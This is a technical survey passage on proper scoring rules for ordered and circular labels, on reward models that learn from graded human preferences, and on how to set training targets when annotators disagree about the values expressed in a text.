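The ranked probability score is a penalty that takes account of distance and is also strictly proper. It dates from 1969 and is popular in weather forecasting. It replaces the choice between ordered labels with a series of yes-or-no questions. For the labels A, B and C, the questions are "Is it A?" and "Is it A or B?" The model's statement implies a probability of yes for each question. The score squares the gap between each probability and the right answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), then adds up the squares. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes it as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities.

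If the right label is A, the answer to both questions is yes. A model that puts all its probability on B gets the first question wrong and the second right, so it scores 1. One that puts it all on C gets both wrong and scores 2. (Galdran divides by the number of questions, which makes the scores 0.5 and 1.) The Brier score was 2 in both cases.

The score is sensitive to distance because each further step from the right label makes the answer to one more question wrong. It is proper because the expected squared gap on each question is smallest when the stated probability equals the true probability of yes. For the wedding sentence, those true probabilities are 45% for "Is it A?" and 55% for "Is it A or B?", and only 45/10/45 gives both. Schoenfield's measure for the number of planets works the same way.

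The table gives the expected penalties for three statements about the wedding sentence.

| Stated probabilities | Brier score | Expected distance | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45/10/45 | 0.585 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| 100/0/0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0/100/0 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Only the expected distance makes false certainty in B the best choice. But the ranked probability score still ranks 0/100/0 ahead of 100/0/0, while the Brier score ranks it far behind. If a model can't express the split, perhaps because it always commits to one label, the ranked probability score favors the compromise, B, as the expected distance does. The ranked probability score's sensitivity to distance doesn't change which answer is best, but it considerably changes the order of the others. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited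 data, so the choice among them should depend on the use.

Some researchers doubt that a score for probabilities should take the distance between outcomes into account. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, compared scores on simulated forecasts of matches, where a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. The logarithmic score, which is the same as cross-entropy and depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, outperformed both the Brier score and the ranked probability score. Gneiting and Raftery report that the statistician José Bernardo defended scores of that kind as the right way to judge a scientist's conclusions, and that atmospheric scientists disagreed. This dispute is narrower than the one about partial credit for single answers, because both sides use scores under which forecasters can expect to do best by reporting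 the probabilities they believe.

### Which distance to square

Hou and colleagues trained with a formula they call the squared earth mover's distance. When there is a single right label, it is the same as the ranked probability score, which squares the gap on each question and then adds the squares. The name suggests adding the gaps first and then squaring the total, but that version isn't proper.

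Galdran proposes a score based on expected distance as a repair for the ranked probability score. He objects that when B is the right label, the ranked probability score rates 30/40/30 better than 45/50/5 (0.09 against 0.1025 on his scale, where lower is better), although 45/50/5 puts more probability on B. His alternative averages the sizes of the gaps between the predicted and actual cumulative probabilities, then squares the average. This reverses the order (0.09 against 0.0625). With a single right label, the sum of the gaps is the expected distance. For the wedding sentence, the honest statement has an expected penalty of 0.245 on the new score, while 0/100/0 has 0.225. The new score is therefore not a proper scoring rule, although Galdran calls it one, because a model can lower its expected penalty by misreporting its probabilities. He also argues that the Brier score is proper because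 it is never negative and reaches 0 when the prediction matches the label. The Brier score is proper, but not for that reason, since the expected distance meets both conditions and isn't proper.

Squaring the earth mover's distance changes the model's best response only when training compares the model with one label at a time. *NIMA* (2017), a system that predicts how people will rate photographs, uses the squared form with the whole distribution of human ratings as the target. The plain distance would have the same best response there, because it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Averaged over single labels, however, the plain distance becomes the expected distance, and the best response is to put all the probability on one label. The squared form's best response is still the whole distribution. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017)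 reports a test of this in which networks learned to predict the year of a song from its sound. The plain distance on single labels gave significantly worse predictions than the squared form.

### Distances that are not on a line

The 19 values lie on a circle, where "Is it at or below this label?" makes no sense. Gneiting and Raftery give a more general formula, now known as a kernel score. Written as a penalty, it is

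(average distance from the stated probabilities to the truth) − ½ × (average distance between two labels drawn at random from the stated probabilities)

The term before the minus sign is the improper penalty described earlier. The term after it lowers the penalty for statements that spread their probability, which offsets the incentive to feign certainty. For the wedding sentence, two labels drawn from 45/10/45 are 0.99 steps apart on average. The deduction is half that distance, so the expected penalty for the honest statement is 0.99 − 0.495 = 0.495, as with the ranked probability score. The statement 0/100/0 gets no deduction, so its expected penalty stays at 0.90.

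Gneiting and Raftery note that this formula works with distance around a circle, and that weather researchers had already used it for directions. With the distances between the 19 values, the formula equals the average squared gap on the 19 questions from the earlier discussion of truthlikeness, each asking whether the right value lies in a particular run of nine neighboring values. Suppose again that a model gives 50% to "Power: dominance" and 25% each to "Power: resources", the right label, and "Universalism: concern". Its kernel score is 0.11, and swapping the probabilities of the two wrong values raises it to 0.27. The Brier score is 0.875 in both cases.

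The score is strictly proper on the 19-value circle but only proper on the older ten-value circle. On the ten-value circle, each value has an exact opposite, and the distances from any value to two opposite values add up to five steps. A model split evenly between two opposite values therefore gets the same score as one split evenly between any other opposite pair, whichever value is right. A developer who used this score alone on the ten-value circle couldn't teach the model which conflict a text is about.

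The table of distances used in the formula must be symmetric. It must also meet a condition that Waghmare and Ziegel explain geometrically, which is that the labels can be placed as points in some space so that the given distances are the squares of the straight-line distances. Suppose a developer sets the distance between neighbors at 0.2 and the distance from A to C at 1. The straight-line distances would then have to be about 0.45 between neighbors and 1 from A to C, which is impossible because the two shorter distances add up to less than 1. With these numbers, someone certain of B has a penalty of 0 for saying so and −0.05 for stating 50/0/50, so lying is better. A developer who gives generous credit for neighbors can cause this problem without any obvious warning.

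Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, show how to build a strictly proper score for any set of labels linked into a connected network. They treat each link as an electrical resistor and use the resistance between two labels as the distance. This gives the ranked probability score when the labels form a line, and a multiple of the Brier score when every label is linked to every other. On a tree, the resistance is the number of links between two labels, so developers who prefer a hierarchy of values can also have a proper score. On the 19-value circle, the resistance grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the distant error is five times as far away as the near miss instead of nine times.

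None of this accounts for some mistakes being worse than others, as they are for the support service. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes a method that does. It uses the model's stated probabilities to choose the decision with the lowest expected penalty, then gives the model the penalty for that decision in the actual case. The score is proper for any table of penalties, so stating honest probabilities never raises the model's expected penalty. But it is usually not strictly proper, and other probabilities often do just as well. For example, the support service should check on the writer whenever the chance of danger is above 9%, so a model that states 20% and one that states 90% lead to the same decision and get the same penalty.

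### When is the compromise answer a good one?

Whether B is a good answer to the wedding sentence depends partly on why the annotators disagree. If they are all estimating the same quantity with some error, the middle of their estimates is a sensible guess. But such errors usually cluster around the middle, where 45/10/45 has a gap, so this split looks much more like two readings of an ambiguous sentence. Shaham, Zaidman and Svirsky (2020), in *Deep Ordinal Regression using Optimal Transport Loss and Unimodal Output Probabilities*, write that developers often want single-peaked predictions when labels are ordered, and present a model that guarantees them. Such a model can't output 45/10/45. With cross-entropy as the penalty, the closest it could get is 45/27.5/27.5 or its mirror image, which would understate one of the two groups by more than a third.

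A compromise can also be right when someone has to make a single decision on behalf of everybody. Suppose A, B and C are what a moderator might do with a post: leave it up, add a warning, or remove it. If people split 45/10/45, a warning may well be the decision that the most people can live with. An adjacent credit of 0.6 would then mean that people who wanted the post left alone or removed find a warning 60% as good as getting their way. A developer could ask them how good they find it, and if they said 30%, the warning would no longer have the highest expected credit.

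No such compromise is available when the model's task is to report what a text expresses. B means that the wedding sentence is neither for nor against tradition. Nine out of ten annotators chose A or C, so they disagree about which side the sentence takes but agree that B is wrong. A historian who used the model to study attitudes in a thousand sentences like this one would conclude that the writers didn't care about tradition. The historian couldn't discover the mistake from the answers, because the model would give the same label to a sentence that everyone reads as neutral, such as "The wedding is on Saturday".

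A model that states 45/10/45 can serve both users. The moderator can apply a credit of 0.6 to those probabilities and get B, while the historian can see that readers are divided. Once the model has learned to answer B, the historian cannot recover the 45/10/45 split from its answer.

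## How do reward models learn from preferences stated in degrees?

The formulas in the previous section need a label for each item, but developers often have only comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better, and sometimes by how much. A reward model that learned from these degrees of preference might score a near miss slightly below the right answer and a distant error far below it, without anyone having to choose a distance between labels.

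Suppose a policy writes three equally clear explanations of the sanctions sentence that differ only in the value given as the answer. The first gives "Power: resources", which is correct, the second gives "Power: dominance", and the third gives "Universalism: concern". An annotator judges the first slightly better than the second and significantly better than the third.

### The Bradley–Terry model

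Most reward models build on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward r, and the chance that someone prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns a reward gap of 0 into 50%, a gap of 1 into 73% and a gap of 3 into 95%. Training minimizes the cross-entropy:

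loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal rewards, 0.31 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, and 0.05 when it is higher by 3, so training pushes the preferred response's reward up and the other's down.

This loss doesn't use preference strength. Lambert notes that the most common practice is to reduce graded preferences to "chosen" and "rejected". Both of the annotator's comparisons then become "better", and the data don't rank the "dominance" explanation against the "concern" one. With the strengths, we can infer that "dominance" beats "concern" even though nobody compared them. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) make this argument for recording strength in *ResponseRank*. Dropping strength, like using a binary reward, treats the near miss and the distant error alike.

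Repeated comparisons could restore some of the difference. If 60% of people preferred "resources" to "dominance" and 95% preferred it to "concern", the Bradley–Terry gaps would be 0.41 and 2.94. But Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that preference datasets often have only one comparison per prompt. They also show that choices alone reveal only the size of a reward gap relative to the noise in people's judgments. Doubling both the gap and the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so a 95% split could come from a large difference or from a small one that nearly everyone notices.

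### Three fixes with constants set by hand

Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) rated their chosen response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta put this rating into the loss as a margin, m:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected − m)

One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. At a reward gap of 1, the margin of 3 raises the loss for a "significantly better" pair from 0.31 to 2.13, so training pushes much harder to widen the gap. Accuracy at picking the preferred response on helpfulness data rose only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%, and to 63.0% with margins a third as large. The larger margins helped most on "significantly better" pairs (79.1% to 80.7%) and slightly lowered accuracy on the most similar pairs (54.5% to 54.3%). Meta later removed the margin because its improvements diminished with more data, according to *The Llama 3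 Herd of Models* (2024).

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the constant outside the logarithm:

loss = −m × log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Scaling multiplies the loss for each pair of responses by the strength of the preference, from 1 for slight to 3 for strong, so one strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. A 70-billion-parameter model was tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. It scored 91.5% with the plain loss, 91.5% with margins and 92.7% with scaling.

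The third fix uses soft labels. Instead of treating the preferred response as certain to be better, the developer assigns a probability p to each degree and trains with cross-entropy:

loss = −p × log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) − (1 − p) × log σ(r_rejected − r_preferred)

Typical values are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, from the strongest preference to the weakest. The loss is lowest when the gap equals log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.94 for the strongest preference and 0.62 for the weakest.

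Of the three methods, only soft labels set a target for the gap between two scores. Under the margin and scaled losses, a wider gap always lowers the loss for a single pair, even one labeled "slightly better". Neither formula stops the model from scoring the "dominance" explanation as far below the "resources" explanation as it scores the "concern" explanation.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that none of the three fixes explains how people choose a degree, so developers have to guess the constants. For example, they must guess whether "significantly better" should count two or three times as much as "slightly better", and guess again if they add a fifth degree. *APLOT* (2025) likewise criticizes margins as fixed or heuristic, and adds that they require extra annotation. The objection is fair, but a guessed constant can still be useful. Khorasani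 and colleagues tested equally spaced margins in direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When a reward model judged the results, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with margins won 54.8% of 800 contests against one trained without them. A 1-billion-parameter policy won 50.6%, which is no clear gain.

### Degrees as shares of a crowd

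Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, justify the soft-label formula by treating each degree as an estimate of the share of the population that would prefer the first response. "Better" counts as 1, "same" as 0.5 and "worse" as 0, with further degrees in between. They assume only that, for any pair, the average of the annotators' numbers equals the true share. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 article in which Francis Galton reported that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was off by one pound.

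If 80% of people would prefer the first response, binary labels are 1 for 80% of annotators and 0 for the rest. If annotators can also choose "same", 60% might answer 1 and 40% answer 0.5. Both sets average 0.8, so with unlimited data a reward model would learn the same thing from either. But the label variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06, which helps when data are limited. Liu and colleagues' main theorem is that, under their assumption, Rademacher complexity (a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise) is never higher with ordinal labels than with binary ones. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee against overfitting, but it doesn't ensure that any particular reward model improves.

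Their experiments used a large reward model's probability for each pair instead of people's degrees of preference. They drew labels from those probabilities in a way that made the assumption true.

| Labels | RewardBench accuracy, Llama (1 billion parameters) | RewardBench accuracy, Gemma (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three degrees | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five degrees | 81.0% | 85.8% |

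Most of the gain came from adding "same", and finer degrees added less than a point.

The assumption is harder to defend for real annotators. If two explanations are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly everyone would prefer the clean one, but only slightly. If "slightly better" counts as 0.75, the average label will be well below the share of people who prefer the clean explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This would bring the labels closer to the assumption, but they would then measure agreement rather than how much better one response is.

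### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues keep the degrees as ordered categories and let training decide where one ends and the next begins. Their reward model scores two responses and takes the difference, s. Six thresholds divide the possible values of s into seven intervals, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". We can picture an annotator who perceives s with some random error and chooses the label for the interval where the perceived value falls. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the probability of a label is

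P(label) = σ(upper threshold − s) − σ(lower threshold − s)

Statisticians call this an ordered logit model. Suppose the thresholds are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and the "resources" explanation has a reward 2 higher than the "dominance" one. The gap is in the interval from 1 to 3, which belongs to "slightly better". The probability of that label is σ(1) − σ(−1) = 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The negative log-likelihood loss is then −log 0.46, or 0.77. Other labels for the same pair would give these losses:

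| Annotator's label | Probability | Negative log-likelihood | All-threshold loss | Plain Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 4.7% | 3.05 | 4.73 | 0.13 |
| Better | 22.2% | 1.51 | 1.73 | 0.13 |
| Slightly better | 46.2% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| About equal | 22.2% | 1.51 | 1.73 | none |
| Slightly worse | 4.1% | 3.20 | 4.73 | 2.13 |
| Worse | 0.6% | 5.15 | 9.73 | 2.13 |
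| Significantly worse | 0.1% | 7.00 | 16.73 | 2.13 |

Unlike the margin and scaled losses, both ordinal losses can penalize a gap for being too wide. If the reward model scored the "dominance" explanation 4 points below the right one, the negative log-likelihood for "slightly better" would double to 1.51. A model trained with this formula can therefore learn that a near miss is only slightly worse.

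The all-threshold loss adds up six penalties, one per threshold. If the annotator chose "significantly better", the gap should be above all six thresholds. A gap of 2 is below the thresholds at 3 and 5, which contribute 1.31 and 3.05 to the total loss of 4.73. The ranked probability score works similarly, with one yes-or-no question for each boundary, but it squares the differences in probability. The negative log-likelihood depends only on the probability of the label the annotator chose. It is cross-entropy with seven ordered labels, and the order matters only because one number, s, determines all seven probabilities.

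Neither loss has a finite best solution if the model can fit all its training pairs. Doubling every reward and threshold in the example keeps the gap in the middle of its interval, but the negative log-likelihood falls from 0.77 to 0.27 and the all-threshold loss from 0.73 to 0.26. At ten times the original size, the negative log-likelihood is about 0.0001. Training could therefore keep lowering the loss by inflating the rewards and thresholds without learning anything about the responses. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding a regularization penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. The penalty keeps the thresholds small, and the rewards have to stay small to fit between them.

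### What the experiments found

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on two sets of human comparisons, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr). They compared their losses with the older margin, scaled and soft-label losses. Their best version used the negative log-likelihood with symmetric thresholds, so that "better" and "worse" need gaps of the same size in opposite directions. They tested each of the six pairings of data and model on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, and this version had the highest average in 7 of the 12 comparisons. One of the older methods had the highest in four. All runs used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

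The all-threshold loss, whose penalty grows fastest with the size of the miss, scored best in only one comparison. Its RewardBench average over the six pairings was 75.3%, against 78.5% for the best version, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the all-threshold loss ran without the symmetry constraint. The negative log-likelihood without that constraint averaged 75.1%, so the steeper penalty seems to have made almost no difference.

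In one pairing, Llama trained on HelpSteer2, the best ordinal version made fewer and smaller errors than plain Bradley–Terry. It ranked the worse response higher in 282 of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 433 for plain Bradley–Terry. When plain Bradley–Terry was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by 3.827 on average and by as much as 20. The ordinal model's errors averaged 0.501, and none exceeded about 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the drop in the average as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors.

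The ordinal model also predicted degrees of preference. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, about 55% of its predictions on validation data were exactly right and about 85% were within one level. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. "Within one level" is a generous standard when most preferences are mild. By Wang and colleagues' figures, about 55% of HelpSteer2 pairs are labeled 0 or one level either side, so a model that always answered "about equal" would meet that standard about 55% of the time. The ordinal model clearly beats this baseline, but the older fixes do not. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the margin, soft-label and scaled models after training, those models were within one level only 48.7%, 47.8% and 37.1% of the time.

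A label of 0 in HelpSteer2 often means that annotators disagreed about which response was better. Wang and colleagues didn't let annotators rate two responses as equal, and they calculated each label by averaging the three most similar ratings and rounding. A model with a single reward gap can't distinguish disagreement between annotators from a belief that the responses are equally good.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested how much the exact degrees matter by randomly shifting every training label one level up or down. The RewardBench average stayed about the same (84.6% against 84.3%). They take this as evidence of robustness, and upward and downward shifts do roughly cancel out. But the result also means that a good score on a benchmark that checks only which response wins is weak evidence that a model has learned fine differences in strength of preference.

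### Are the error margins on a common scale?

Rescaling a model's rewards changes its error margins but not its error count. If we multiplied all the ordinal model's rewards by 7.6, it would still make 282 errors, but its mean error margin would be about 3.8, the same as plain Bradley–Terry's. Only the ordinal model had a penalty to keep its rewards small. In addition, once plain Bradley–Terry ranks its training pairs correctly, inflating the rewards can lower its loss further. Wang and colleagues report that rewards from one of their Bradley–Terry models ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench responses.

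The raw margins may still be worth comparing, because under the Bradley–Terry model a reward gap implies a probability. A gap of 3.827 means 98% confidence in the wrong response, and a gap of 0.501 means about 62%. By that reading, plain Bradley–Terry was badly overconfident. But regularization alone might have fixed this without any information about preference strength, and Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test a regularized Bradley–Terry model. They also didn't divide each model's error margins by its typical gap on pairs it ranked correctly, which would have put the two models' margins on a common scale.

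The scale of the rewards may not affect the policy. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying every reward by 7.6 leaves the advantages unchanged. Other algorithms, such as PPO, can be more sensitive to scale. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted reward gaps, which doesn't depend on scale. This requires true rewards, which real preference data generally lack.

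### Safety

RewardBench's safety category tests whether a reward model prefers refusing unsafe requests and complying with requests that only seem unsafe. This is the part of the benchmarks closest to a value judgment, and changes in it may not show in the average. In Wang and colleagues' tests, margins left the overall score unchanged at 91.5% but raised the safety score from 90.5% to 94.6%. Scaling raised the safety score to 93.2%.

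The next table compares safety scores for Afsharrad and colleagues' best ordinal version with the highest score among the three older fixes.

| Data and model | RewardBench, ordinal | RewardBench, best older fix | RM-Bench, ordinal | RM-Bench, best older fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 89.7% | 88.5% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 70.8% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 83.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.1% | 85.7% | 83.5% | 85.6% |
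| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.8% | 82.3% | 88.1% | 86.2% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 69.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 71.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 75.3% | 72.3% | 72.7% | 69.3% |

The ordinal version scores higher in five of six comparisons on RM-Bench but only two of six on RewardBench, where it trails by about ten points or more in two cases. Picking the best of three older fixes after the fact favors the older fixes, but even allowing for that, learned thresholds show no consistent safety advantage.

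### Does strength of preference measure distance between values?

In the invented example, the three explanations differ only in the value they name, so the annotator's degrees measure how much worse each wrong value is. Real pairs usually differ in many ways. A rating of "slightly better" may mean that the values are close, or that a much worse value came with a much better explanation. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 are general collections of prompts and don't isolate values. To learn how far apart values are, a developer would have to write pairs that differ only in the value, which none of these studies did.

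The degrees carry some information, since stronger preferences are more reproducible. Khorasani and colleagues took HelpSteer3 pairs where all but one of the annotators agreed on the better response, and checked whether the remaining annotator agreed too. That annotator agreed 96.4% of the time when the others' preferences were weak, and 100% when they were moderate or strong. This doesn't show that the steps between degrees are equal. Kaufmann and colleagues found that training on stated strength raised a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Using agreement between annotators as the measure of strength raised it by 3.0 points.

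Even perfect strength data would measure how much better one answer is than another for a given text, not how far apart the two values are on the circle. "Power: dominance" and "Face" are each one step from "Power: resources", on opposite sides, so they are two steps apart. If an annotator found both equally, slightly worse than the right answer for the sanctions sentence, a reward model could give them the same reward. This may be an advantage for partial credit, because the reward only has to reflect how bad each answer is for the text in question. Comparisons could even capture the support service's asymmetric errors, if annotators knew what the service would do with the answer.

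## What should the target be when people disagree about the value at stake?

Rewards and training penalties both compare a model's answer with a target, and when annotators disagree, the developer has to choose that target. In the invented example from the first section, six of ten annotators label the sanctions sentence "Power: resources", three label it "Security: societal" and one labels it "Power: dominance". The simplest target is the majority label. The developer could instead ask the model for probabilities and use the annotator distribution, 60/30/10, as the target. Or the model could predict each annotator's label separately, with the label that person gave as the target.

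### Perspectivism

Most developers use the majority label. Perspectivists think developers should keep annotators' differing judgments as data instead of averaging them away as noise. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a weak form of this view from a strong one. Weak perspectivists collect labels from many people and merge them into one label per item, usually by a vote. Strong perspectivists keep every label through training and evaluation.

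The easiest way to keep every label is to include each item once per annotator. The sanctions sentence would appear in the training data six times as "Power: resources", three times as "Security: societal" and once as "Power: dominance". As with the wedding sentence, cross-entropy would teach a model to reproduce the 60/30/10 split, but a binary reward would still teach it to always answer "Power: resources". Strong perspectivism therefore needs both data and a reward that preserve the disagreement.

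The main argument for the strong form is that some items have no single right label, so a vote makes a label look certain when it shouldn't. Basile and colleagues add that users can see from disagreement which cases are borderline. Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, also make a fairness argument about abusive language. The people who face the most online harassment are often a minority of annotators, so a vote can hide the views of those who know it best. In one of their datasets, three Muslim immigrants and three other people labeled tweets about Brexit for hate speech. If the two groups disagreed about a tweet, the vote would be tied, and adding one more annotator who wasn't a Muslim immigrant could decide it against the immigrants.

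Basile and colleagues acknowledge that strong perspectivism has drawbacks. Several annotators cost more than one, many training methods expect a single label, and models are harder to evaluate without one.

### How much of the disagreement is error?

One objection to training a model on every label is that it also learns the mistakes annotators make when they get tired, misread sentences or click the wrong button. Basile and colleagues accept that "errors, inattention or negligence" cause some of the disagreement, and list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem.

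Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate legitimate variation in labels from error by asking annotators for reasons. Their task was natural language inference (NLI), in which people decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of texts and explained each label. All four then judged whether each of the 1,933 explained labels, including their own, made sense. A label with a valid reason counts as variation, and one without counts as error. The same test would work for values. An annotator who chose "Security: societal" because sanctions protect the allied countries has a reason that others can accept even if they prefer another label, while someone who chose "Hedonism" by accident has no such reason. The test takes a lot of human work, though, and GPT-4, the best automatic method tested, was worse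 than people at finding the errors.

Random slips should also leave a different pattern from real disagreement, with a few labels scattered around the most popular one. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which trains a reward model to predict a spread of human ratings instead of one score, reports that repeated ratings of the same item often form separate clusters. The clusters were clearer for subjective qualities.

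Voting doesn't reliably correct errors either, because most datasets have few annotators per item. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 for a yes-or-no question. If 12 people guessed at random, ten or more would agree about 4% of the time. With five people, even a unanimous vote would occur 6% of the time.

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compared annotators' explanations in NLI and found that people who chose the same label often gave different kinds of reasons for it. Label counts can therefore understate how differently people read a text.

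### How far do people agree about the values in a post?

Epstein and colleagues measured how much people disagree about the values expressed in a post. They recruited 1,079 Americans, and each person rated how strongly 30 posts from X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6. The final set had 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters each. To compare two people's ratings of a post, the researchers used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both put the 19 values in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

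| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| A model personalized to the rater | 0.334 |

Agreement between pairs of raters was low, although all of them had completed a short training and passed a test on the values. For example, everyone who rated a post saying "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it expressed "Universalism: concern", and no one thought it expressed "Tradition", but they were divided over "Humility".

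The low figure is partly due to the measure, which Epstein and colleagues call extremely conservative. Most ratings are 0, so a small change in a rating can move a value many places in the ranking. The measure also ignores how close values are on the circle. If one person sees only "Power: resources" in a post and another sees only "Power: dominance", their correlation is −0.06, the same as if the second person had seen only "Universalism: concern". A measure that gave partial credit for neighboring values might well find more agreement.

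Some of the disagreement is systematic. For eight of the 19 values, including both kinds of power, people who held a value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, but that doesn't mean every reading is equally good. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read, and a developer might reasonably want to remove that effect instead of teaching it to a model.

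The personalized model combined the fine-tuned model's predictions with a person's answers to 25 calibration questions. It raised the correlation by only 0.04, so most of what these models could predict was common to the raters. Personalization changed the predictions most for "Humility" and the two kinds of benevolence. Raters also disagreed most about those values, differing from the consensus by 1.5 to 1.6 points on average. The gap was about 0.7 points for each kind of power and 0.4 for "Security: personal". These small gaps may only mean that the values were rare, since raters agree closely when nearly all of them give a value 0.

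### Predicting the split or predicting each person

The largest comparison of methods for learning from disagreement is a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi). *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third competition, which had 15 teams and four datasets.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Labels | Items | Annotators per item |
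|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | How sarcastic a reply is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 |
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | Yes or no | 18,778 | About 5 |
| Par | Whether two questions mean the same | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether one text implies another | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 500 | 4 |

None of the datasets is about values. The sarcasm and irony datasets are probably the closest, because the reader has to infer an attitude that the writer doesn't state.

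In Task A, teams predicted the distribution of annotators' answers for each item. In Task B, they predicted each annotator's answer. When the answers were categories, the organizers ignored how close the categories were to each other. They scored Task A by the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares, and Task B by the proportion of wrong labels. On the two rating scales, they gave credit for closeness. They scored Task A by the earth mover's distance and Task B by the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, as a fraction of the scale.

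An item from Par shows how much the choice of target matters. Four annotators judged whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" and answered −3, −1, 4 and 5.

| Prediction | Manhattan distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% each on −3, −1, 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% each on −4, −2, 3 and 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 100% on 4 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| 100% on 1 | 2 | 3.25 |

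The second prediction is one point too low for every annotator but has the right shape, and the third misses the split completely. The Manhattan distance gives them the same score, while the earth mover's distance scores the second clearly better. But the earth mover's distance gives the same score to 4, which one annotator chose, and to 1, which nobody chose and which lies in the gap between the two camps.

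The Opt-ICL team came first in both tasks. In Task A, DeMeVa was second and twinhter third. All three predicted each annotator's labels first and then combined them into a distribution. In 2023, Vitsakis and colleagues tried the same approach, and its cross-entropy was worse on all four of their datasets than that of a model that predicted the distribution directly (0.76 against 0.43 on the Brexit tweets). They trained a separate output layer for each annotator, and one dataset had more than 800 annotators, many with very few labels. The later systems used one model for all annotators and specified whose label to predict, which may be why they did better.

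The gains varied in size. On sarcasm, Opt-ICL's predictions of individual ratings were off by 16% of the scale, compared with 24% for a baseline that always gave the most common rating. Annotators in that dataset rated about 37 replies each, close to the 30 posts each in Epstein and colleagues' study, so the sarcasm result is mildly encouraging for value data. On irony, Opt-ICL got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Twinhter, which used a much smaller language model, won Task B on the two datasets where the same four people annotated every item and explained their answers. Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether these methods work for new people.

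Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the second-placed system in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*. They had GPT-4o predict each annotator's label for a new item from ten of that person's past labels, then counted the predictions for all the item's annotators. They chose the ten examples either for similarity to the new item or to match the annotator's usual proportions of labels. Matching the proportions worked slightly better on sarcasm (an earth mover's distance of 0.79 against 0.84). Adding the annotators' explanations reduced the distance on Par from 1.25 to 1.12. The predictions also reflected personal habits, such as one annotator's tendency to choose the rating 0.

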